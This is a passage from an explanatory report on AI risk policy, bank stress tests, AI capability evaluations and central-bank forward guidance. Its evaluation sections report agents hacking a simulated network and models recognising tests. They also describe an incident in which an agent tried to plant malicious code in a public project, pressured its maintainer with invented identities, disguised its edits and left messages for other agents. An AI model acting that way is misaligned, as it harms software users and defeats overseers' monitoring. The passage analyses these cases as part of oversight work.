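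Productivity of at least 0.57 of the fitted value is necessary but may not be enough, since a company that puts everything into safety research never builds the final model. Gan tests a plan called "learn-then-replay", in which all compute goes into safety research for 12 months and capability stands still. Compute quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow its original 18-month path with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50. The other 87.5 per cent goes to safety research. The step hazard of the last advance doubles the final hazard, so S must reach 4.74. The plan achieves this if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Whether any rule works between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

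The plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2 per cent risk at the fitted productivity. Full speed carries a 75 per cent risk at the fitted productivity and a higher one at 0.69. Because the company serves nobody until month 30, customers lose all the value they would have received from AI services over the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 per cent, because services become much more valuable after the final model arrives. Gan's model does not include investors, and it is hard to see who would finance a company with no customers for two and a half years.

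Better evidence about safety research would let the regulator keep the promise with a much smaller loss. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, it could let the company learn for 7.5 months and then give about 39 per cent of its compute to customers. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 per cent, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. In this model the regulator has to choose a lower bound on productivity, which plays the role of θ in robust control but has the advantage that researchers can gather evidence about it. They cannot observe averted catastrophes, but they could measure how quickly new methods reduce dangerous behaviour in tests and whether those methods still work on stronger models.

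It matters a great deal whether safety knowledge stays useful. If half of it becomes useless during development, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 and fails even at the fitted value. Other changes matter less. If development takes 36 months at full speed, the two bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, though the loss to customers rises to 43 per cent. Many experts put the risk far below 75 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The bounds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 at those estimates, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling in step with the risk.

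A monthly ceiling on hazard does not guarantee a low overall risk. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under learn-then-replay is low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. Gan notes that a budget for total hazard would limit the overall risk directly.

### When slowing down raises the risk

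Gan also compares simpler rules, each set to cause about a year of delay except the last in the table, which causes none. The table shows the change in the risk of catastrophe under each rule, in percentage points, from 75 per cent at full speed.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
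| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |
| Model lag | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| More safety research at customers' expense | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

Compute floors cut the share of compute for capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent and raise the share for safety research to 25 per cent. The extra months are very valuable if safety research works. If it achieves nothing, the company spends 30 months instead of 18 using dangerous models, and the risk rises by 5.4 points. The model lag does worse because most of its delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

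An early pause lowers the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything from it, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead. The result assumes that advancing the same distance faster is no more dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work gives reason to doubt.

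Compute floors and pauses fix the dates and let the risk vary with the productivity of safety research, whereas a ceiling fixes the monthly hazard and lets the dates vary. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's original ceiling delays development by 25 months. At a quarter, it delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 points, because the company spends so long at a low but nonzero hazard. The last entry for the ceiling follows from his equations. If safety research achieved nothing, development would stall once the models in use produced the whole permitted hazard by themselves, and five years at the ceiling would bring the risk to 95 per cent. A regulator who imposed only a ceiling as a precaution against weak safety research would therefore do the most harm if that research did prove weak.

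Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late does poorly in this setting. With the fitted numbers, a 12-month pause works best at the very start. Waiting helps noticeably only if better models make safety research more productive and old safety knowledge also fades. In a version with both effects, the best start is month 9, when the pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45. At Gan's ceiling, no start date works for a pause of this kind, because the hazard still exceeds the ceiling afterwards.

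### Choosing by regret

Each of these rules depends on one model of AI development. A regulator who has several models and cannot say which is right could use minimax regret. Under this rule, the regulator works out how far each policy falls short of the best policy in each scenario, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The following example uses invented values.

| Policy | Value if speed is safe | Value if speed is dangerous | Largest regret |
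|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Slowdown | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A regulator who looked only at the worst value would choose the halt, which never gives less than 40. Regret also includes the 60 that a halt gives up if speed turns out to be safe, so a regulator who minimises the largest regret would choose the slowdown.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used this method for climate policy. They built 100 model structures by combining published projections of population and economic growth, climate models, and estimates of climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. They found the best emissions path for each structure, then tested all 100 paths in every structure. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty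 years earlier than the path that maximises expected welfare when every structure is given equal probability.

The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases combine high emissions with lasting damage to economic growth. The path with the smallest average regret has almost the same emissions until 2050, so the result does not depend on a single extreme scenario. Rennels and colleagues leave out climate tipping points, and their policies never change as people learn.

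This study would be difficult to repeat for AI. Climate researchers could draw on decades of published models, while economic models of AI catastrophe are few and recent. The climate models also agree that faster emissions cuts reduce warming, whereas AI models disagree about whether delay reduces danger, as Gan's table shows. Both delaying and not delaying could therefore lead to large regret, and the answer would depend on which extreme scenarios the analysts included.

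Extreme losses can also determine the choice under the regret rule. In the example, if speed is dangerous, suppose full speed is worth −1,000 and a slowdown is worth −100 because it leaves some risk of catastrophe. The slowdown's largest regret becomes 140, and the regulator chooses the halt. The choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose the original values still hold, but the regulator can also choose a worldwide halt with inspections, worth 10 if speed is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets are now 100 for full speed, 70 for the slowdown, 60 for the ordinary halt and 90 for the worldwide one. Adding the worldwide halt makes the regulator switch from the slowdown to the ordinary halt, even though the worldwide halt is not chosen.

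### Resilience instead of a speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly whatever the technology can do. They doubt that anyone can attach useful probabilities to an AI catastrophe, so they recommend that governments adopt policies that help across a wide range of futures instead of looking for the right speed of development. They call this resilience, meaning that society prepares to limit the damage from failures it cannot foresee and to recover from them. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences fit this approach. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

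Resilience reduces the loss from a disaster, whereas a speed limit reduces the chance of one. In the robust control formula, a smaller loss also lowers the worst-case probability, which is a reason to value resilience. With θ at 20, a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100 has a worst-case probability of 60 per cent. If better preparation halves the loss, the worst-case probability falls to 11 per cent, without anyone having to agree on how likely the disaster is.

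Several proposals take a similar approach. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes having leading companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. Little would be lost by such disclosure if AI turned out to be harmless, and it would give a regulator evidence for changing a speed limit or raising the lower bound on the productivity of safety research.

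A policy that is "low-regret" in this sense has low regret only in scenarios where AI is harmless. If speed is dangerous and a company loses control of a powerful system, disclosure alone will do far worse than the best policy. Resilience also works only if society survives the failure and can repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on it because they expect harms that people have time to notice and contain. Anyone who gives serious weight to a permanent loss of control still needs a rule for how fast to develop AI.

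## Stress tests for banks and for AI models

Worst-case rules for AI depend on estimates that nobody can yet check, such as the productivity of safety research. Stress tests need fewer such estimates. The regulator describes one disaster in detail and estimates how an institution would fare if it happened, without assigning it a probability. Bank supervisors have relied on these tests since the 2008 financial crisis. AI evaluators do something similar when they give a model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. The two practices developed separately, so this comparison is an inference from how each works, not a published finding.

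### From a scenario to a required buffer

A bank's capital is what would remain for its shareholders if it sold its assets and repaid its depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safe while enough of it is left. Regulators divide capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), US government bonds count at zero, most mortgages at half their value, and most corporate loans in full.

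A hypothetical bank has $40 billion of government bonds, $40 billion of mortgages, $80 billion of corporate loans and $12 billion of capital. With risk weights of 0, 50 and 100 per cent respectively, its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion, so its capital ratio is 12 per cent.

To build the scenario for the Federal Reserve's stress test, staff set a path for unemployment, which must peak at 10 per cent or more, and fit other variables to it, such as house prices, share prices and interest rates. The pattern comes from American recessions since the Second World War, in which inflation and interest rates typically fell, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Staff then run the Federal Reserve's own models on detailed data from each bank to project its losses and earnings over a little more than two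 years.

Suppose they project that the invented bank will lose 2 per cent of its mortgages and 6 per cent of its corporate loans, a total of $5.6 billion, and will earn $2.8 billion before those losses. Its capital falls to $9.2 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points. The required buffer is

buffer = max(fall in ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, 2.5%)

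Dividends of $0.7 billion add 0.7 points, which brings the buffer to 3.5 per cent. The bank must hold this on top of a 4.5 per cent minimum, so it needs 8 per cent and has 12. If its ratio falls below 8 per cent, the rules limit its dividends and share buybacks. Eight banks that regulators class as globally systemically important must also meet a capital surcharge.

| | Lower earnings | Higher earnings |
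|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start ($ billion) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Projected loan losses ($ billion) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Projected earnings before losses ($ billion) | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Capital at the lowest point ($ billion) | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Fall in the capital ratio (points) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Required buffer (per cent) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Total requirement (per cent) | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Higher projected earnings lower a bank's capital requirement even if its loans stay the same. The Federal Reserve projected that large banks' capital ratios would fall by 2.8 points in its 2024 stress test and by 1.6 points in its 2026 test. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the smaller fall to higher projected revenue, helped by higher long-term interest rates, rather than to smaller losses.

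### The first American test

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks were solvent, and the banks could not resolve their doubts. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury Department at the time, describes the government's response in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Supervisors tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected, reviewed the banks' own data and assumptions, and published the result for each bank. They told 10 of the 19 to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine raised the money from private investors, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, got it from the Treasury.

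Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the price of insuring large banks' debt fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. The scenario was not especially accurate, since supervisors had assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 per cent in 2009 and it averaged 9.3 per cent. But investors had been assuming the worst about every bank, and the test gave them figures for each one. Barr also gives much of the credit to the government's promise of capital for banks that could not raise it. Without that promise, announcing that a bank was short of capital might have started a run on it.

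Large banks' capital ratios have since risen from roughly 5 per cent to 12 per cent or more. Barr says the tests contributed directly. That is plausible, but Congress and regulators also tightened several other capital rules in the same years.

### Tests that missed the danger

Before 2008, the US government stress-tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Each had to hold enough capital to survive a scenario that their regulator had written into a rule. In July 2008 the regulator still called both adequately capitalised. The government took them over in September, and the rescue eventually cost more than $180 billion.

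*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator had fitted this test's mortgage model to old data and never updated it as lending standards changed, and that the test's house-price scenario was too mild. Barr cites the test as one that "became formulaic".

In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but in November the Irish government asked for an international bailout, mainly because of its banks' losses. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a post-stress capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, twice the pass mark, and in October the French and Belgian governments had to break it up. Dexia depended on short-term loans from other institutions, which stopped lending as they grew worried about its government bonds. A capital test measures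 whether a bank can absorb losses, but a bank can run out of cash well before its capital is gone.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with a capital ratio of about 12 per cent, like the invented bank above. It held many long-term bonds bought when interest rates were low, and their market value fell when the Federal Reserve raised its rate by about 4.5 points in a year. By the end of 2022, the unrecognised losses on the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. After the bank had to sell other bonds at a loss, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

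The invented bank shows why a standard stress test would not have caught this. Suppose its $40 billion of bonds lose 6 per cent of their value for each point that interest rates rise. A three-point rise costs the bank $7.2 billion, and its true ratio falls from 12 per cent to 4.8. If it does not sell the bonds, accounting rules may let it keep reporting 12 per cent. In the official scenario, interest rates fall, so the bonds gain value.

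Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have helped, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had short-term rates near zero. The Federal Reserve has since explored scenarios with high inflation, but it did not use them to set capital requirements. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the scenario used to set those requirements still omits a recession in which rates stay high, for example after an oil shock. Sims made a similar complaint about robust control.

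### Should banks see the models in advance?

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to change its bank stress test, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public may now comment each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028, each bank's capital buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results. The Federal Reserve expects this to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without changing their overall level, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

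Bank trade groups had sued over the secrecy of the models in December 2024. They argue that the secrecy is unfair because the test sets a legal requirement, the amount of capital a bank must hold, and regulated firms can normally read and contest the rules that bind them. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). In a memo to the board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), staff added that if the models were public, academics and analysts could find mistakes in them and banks could plan their lending with fewer surprises.

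Barr cast the only vote against, for reasons he had set out a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He argued that banks would object to features of the models that raise their requirements but not to those that lower them, so public comment would push requirements down over time. Banks would also move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, and if many did so at once, they would end up holding the same risky assets. Finally, the Federal Reserve could not withdraw the models after publishing them.

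Some evidence supports Barr. In the late 2010s, before full disclosure, some banks bought cheap short-term insurance against a deep recession like the one in the test. It cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but they could not have afforded to keep renewing it in a real recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr also calculated that three of the new models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. Staff expected another model change to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. In their memo, staff conceded that publishing the models could produce a "model monoculture" and delay changes while risks built up.

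The test's timing gives some protection against gaming. Under the proposal, which the final rule largely follows, the test uses each bank's accounts as of 30 September, and the Federal Reserve publishes the draft scenario around 15 October. A bank therefore cannot rearrange its assets to suit that year's scenario, though it can still exploit the models, which change slowly.

Averaging has a different drawback. If the projected fall in the invented bank's ratio rises from 1.6 points one year to 2.8 the next, its buffer will be 2.9 per cent instead of 3.5, and the full increase will arrive a year late. While projected falls are shrinking, as they are now, averaging makes requirements slightly stricter.

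The dispute is hard to settle because one test serves two purposes. A legal requirement should be predictable, but a search for hidden weaknesses works better when banks cannot prepare for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the second point in a remark that Banking Dive reported: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Barr would separate the two purposes by setting buffers through ordinary public regulation and keeping the test as a flexible tool for supervisors, who could run several scenarios a year. He admits that buffers would then fit individual banks less closely. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called his plan poor policy and inconsistent with the law. But the plan would address the banks' main complaint, because the secret models would no longer set any bank's requirement.

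For now the test does neither job fully. The Federal Reserve left buffers unchanged in 2026 while it worked on the reform, even though banks' projected capital fell less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Barr objected that the frozen buffers did not reflect the banks' current risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

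### Dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. They often switch off the safeguards that normally block such requests, because they want to know the most the model can do. Like the severe scenario in a bank stress test, this sets deliberately bad conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its hardest test of this kind on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra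 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network. Real companies may be harder targets, since Zero Energy had no active defenders and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

A bank supervisor compares the projected loss with the capital available to absorb it. Zero Energy provides only the equivalent of the projected loss, because the institute removed the safeguards before the test began. To complete the comparison, evaluators must also measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat. AISI does some of this work separately, and in February 2026 it described an automated method that could break the best-defended systems. Nobody has a formula for combining the results of the two kinds of test.

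The results also lead to different action. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in general, as potential victims, to reassess their resilience. Any duty on OpenAI came from its own safety policy.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. A test that a model passes every time cannot distinguish that model from a stronger one, so evaluators have to keep building harder tests. If they had to follow the Federal Reserve's new procedure, with a draft scenario in October, a final one by February and results in June, models might pass a test before the public had finished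 commenting on it.

Barr's argument against disclosure is stronger for AI than for banks, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its general abilities intact. The banks' argument also applies if a government uses test results to block a release, since a company could reasonably object to a ban based on a test it could not examine. Barr's division of labour suggests that evaluators could keep their exploratory tests secret and change them often, while the rules for deciding whether a company may release a model stay public.

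### No balance sheet and no measured buffer

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns and owes in standard categories, and a supervisor can apply a loss rate to each line. An AI model has no such list, and its developer cannot read its abilities from its internal numbers, so the developer has to discover them by testing. The test results depend on the effort the testers put in, whereas a bank's loans do not become riskier when an examiner spends longer on them. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability.

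AI tests also lack a reliable scale of severity. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives success rates for tasks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (per cent) | GPT-6 Astra (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The figures show a large improvement between the two models. But GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so tasks that seem harder to people are not always harder for a model. In a bank test, by contrast, a deeper recession usually produces larger losses. A regulator also cannot turn a 39 per cent success rate into an expected amount of damage, because the damage depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

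Capital would be the most useful feature of banking to copy. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whatever the cause, so a bank can survive a recession quite unlike the one in its stress test. AI safeguards address particular risks, so a filter that blocks hacking requests does not stop a model from deceiving its developer.

For AI models, time is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a bank's capital buffer. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can restrict who uses dangerous abilities, but anyone can download and alter an open model. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Software makers can use this delay to repair weaknesses before the ability becomes freely available, but it offers no protection against harm from the closed models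 themselves.

### Evaluators inside companies

Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies supplement the annual tests by working with the largest US banks all year, reading internal documents and questioning staff. Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could also stop a bank from paying dividends because its planning was poor, even if it had enough capital to pass the test. It dropped that power after banks complained that the judgement was subjective.

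Amodei's plan would require evaluators inside AI companies, who would play a similar role. An outside tester usually receives a finished model for a limited time. A resident evaluator could see how the company trained the model, which versions employees were already using, and whether managers had ignored a bad result. AISI has taken a step in this direction by attacking leading AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

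Silicon Valley Bank shows that giving supervisors access to a bank is not enough. When the bank failed, its supervisors had 31 open warnings about its practices, roughly three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led, concluded that supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly. An AI evaluator who can only write reports may also struggle to get problems fixed. For AI, the equivalent of a dividend ban would be the power to delay a training run or a release until the company has fixed the problem.

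### Models that can recognise a test

Bank managers know when a stress test is coming and may prepare for it, but the test does not make borrowers any more likely to repay their loans. An AI model, however, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Models can already infer a good deal about their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent running in an isolated environment had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite measures to prevent this. When the institute later replayed one of its own incidents with newer Claude models, they attacked less and stated more often that they were in a test. The replay alone cannot show whether the improvement is real or partly reflects the models' recognition of the test.

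The problem affects some results more than others. A model cannot fake a successful break-in, so the Zero Energy result is sound evidence of what the Astra models can do. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back. Tests of good behaviour are affected most, because a model could behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Evaluators can compare behaviour across many settings, look for signs in the model's reasoning and internal activity that it recognises a test, and monitor the model in real use. Bank supervisors need such methods less because they can check their projections against later loan defaults.

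Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real target as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later counted four such incidents. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Good behaviour in tests would not have prevented this mistake.

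### When a test causes harm

A bank stress test is a calculation, so a supervisor can assume that house prices will fall without causing anyone to lose a house. Publishing a bad result might frighten investors, but in 2009 the government could reduce that risk by promising capital to banks. AI evaluators have to run the model they are worried about, so the test itself can cause damage.

This nearly happened in July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the models internet access, as was common in such tests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

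In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

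The institute could not determine whether the agent believed it was in a test. The agent's instructions sometimes wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have encouraged it to look for illegitimate ones. However, it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

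AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. But a sealed network is less like the conditions in which people use the model, so testers may miss some of its abilities, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers can still learn a lot from sealed tests. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

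### Reverse stress tests and safety cases

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The invented bank can lose $7.5 billion before its ratio reaches the 4.5 per cent minimum. A recession would cause that loss if the bank lost about 12 per cent of its corporate loans, twice the rate in the official scenario. A rise in interest rates of just over three percentage points would also cause it if the bank then had to sell its bonds. Silicon Valley Bank could have found its weakness this way, without waiting for a supervisor to imagine the right scenario.

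The closest AI equivalent is a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer supposes that a catastrophe has happened, lists the ways it could have happened, and gives evidence that each one is blocked. Some safety cases rest on inability, the claim that the model is too weak to cause the harm. In 2024, AISI published a template for inability arguments about hacking. After Zero Energy, OpenAI can hardly make such an argument for the Astra models, and would have to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm.

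The July incident roughly illustrates that argument. For malicious code to get into a project, an agent has to attempt it, a monitor has to miss it, and a human reviewer has to approve it. Suppose agents attempt this in 8 per cent of runs, the rate at which they took unsanctioned actions in July, and the monitor and the reviewer each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, about one run in 1,200 ends in harm. If any agent that fools the monitor also fools the reviewer, the figure is about one in 120. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is difficult to test.

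Even if none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the true rate of such actions could still have been as high as 2.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a company running a million agent tasks a day could expect about 24,000 unsanctioned actions daily.

Bank tests also treat each institution separately. Barr points out that they omit contagion, in which one bank's troubles spread to others, and argues that regulators should choose cautious models to compensate. AI evaluators have seen something comparable. In July one agent left public messages with instructions and accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

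## Forward guidance: promises about future policy and how they fared

A central bank directly controls only the overnight interest rate, but households and firms borrow for years at a time. The rate on a five-year loan is roughly the average of the overnight rates that lenders expect over that time, plus a margin for risk. Suppose lenders expect overnight rates of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 per cent in successive years, an average of 1.2 per cent. If the central bank persuades them that the rises will begin a year later, the average falls to 0.6 per cent, and five-year loans become cheaper today even though the bank has not changed its rate.

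Forward guidance works by changing expectations about future policy. It is most useful when the overnight rate is near zero and the bank has little room to cut it further. Central banks relied on it heavily after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic.

### Why policymakers break good promises

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that policymakers may be right to make a promise and also right to break it when the time comes, even if they are honest, far-sighted and know exactly what their policies will do.

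One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer nobody to build. Suppose houses there would be worth 10 to their owners, levees would cost the government 15, and floods would cause 25 of damage without levees. The government announces that it will never build levees. If people believe this, nobody builds, and society neither gains nor loses. But once the houses are there, levees reduce society's loss from 15 to 5, so the government will build them. People foresee this and build, and society loses 5. A law against building on the plain would prevent this loss.

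This is time inconsistency, the same problem that cautious central banks face in Dupraz and colleagues' model. A plan is valuable partly because it influences what people do before it is carried out. Once they have acted, that influence no longer gives the policymaker a reason to follow through.

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to allow some surprise inflation. The public expects this, so inflation rises but unemployment does not fall.

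### A promise to keep rates low for too long

Japan's overnight interest rate had been within half a point of zero since 1995 when Eggertsson and Woodford asked, in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2003), what a central bank can do once rates are that low. They considered a shock that temporarily makes the neutral interest rate negative, so that even a rate of zero is too high. They proposed that the bank promise to keep its rate low after the economy has recovered, for longer than conditions at that time will justify, because people who expect a boom later spend more now. As they summarised it in *Optimal monetary and fiscal policy in a liquidity trap* (2004), a bank that commits to taking past conditions into account can do much better than one that only looks ahead to its inflation target.

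An invented example shows how a central bank can gain by promising a boom and then be tempted to break the promise. Output is 4 per cent below normal with the interest rate at zero, and each percentage point of boom that people expect next year raises output by one point this year. The loss is the square of this year's shortfall plus the square of next year's boom, so the best promise is a boom of 2 per cent.

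| What happens | Shortfall this year | Boom next year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises nothing | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| People believe the promise and the bank keeps it | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody believes the promise but the bank keeps it | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Next year, when the slump is over, keeping the promise will add 4 to the bank's losses. Breaking it will add nothing, unless the bank's reputation matters later. Suppose that a bank that breaks its promise will not be believed in the next slump. A good reputation would then reduce its losses in that slump by 8, the difference between the first two rows, so keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another such slump is above one half. The incentive is weaker when slumps are rarer. The officials who must keep the promise may also not be the ones who made it.

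### Forecasts and promises

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, named two kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. Delphic guidance, after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do about it, and the bank remains free to change its mind. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Only their reputation holds central bankers to such a commitment.

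The Federal Reserve's wording could be read as a promise or as a forecast. In December 2008 it expected very low rates "for some time", and in March 2009 for "an extended period". In August 2011 it changed this to at least mid-2013, and in January 2012 to late 2014. People who took "late 2014" as a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner had reason to spend more, while those who took it as a sign that officials expected almost three more years of weakness had reason to spend less. Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attended the meetings that produced this wording, yet the paper he co-wrote treats its meaning as an open question.

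### What guidance achieved

Campbell and colleagues measured the effects of guidance by studying how financial market prices moved on the days of Federal Reserve announcements. Statements that changed only the expected path of rates moved government and corporate bond yields both before and after the 2008 crisis. In data from 1996 to 2007, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the rate expected for the next quarter raised two-year and five-year government yields by about 0.02 percentage points. Investors clearly believed that the statements contained information about future policy.

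When the Federal Reserve surprised investors by signalling higher rates, professional forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised their predictions of inflation, the opposite of the textbook effect. They seem to have concluded that officials had seen good news about the economy. Much of the guidance was therefore Delphic in effect, meaning that it was taken as a forecast rather than a promise. A signal of low rates could likewise have made the public more pessimistic about the economy, but there were too few announcements after the crisis to measure this reliably.

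In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a model to estimate how guidance had affected the economy as a whole. They found that in the first years after the crisis, following an interest-rate rule would have produced better results than the Federal Reserve's guidance did. From late 2011, when the Fed's statements began to name dates, guidance appears to have raised output and brought inflation closer to target.

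### The forward guidance puzzle

Standard economic models predict far larger effects than these. In the models, people plan their spending over a lifetime, so their spending this quarter depends on what they expect to spend next quarter:

x(t) = x(t+1) − g(t)

Here x is the output gap, x(t+1) is the gap expected for next quarter, and g is the amount by which the interest rate, after subtracting expected inflation, exceeds its neutral level. Next quarter's gap depends in the same way on the quarter after it, and so on, which gives

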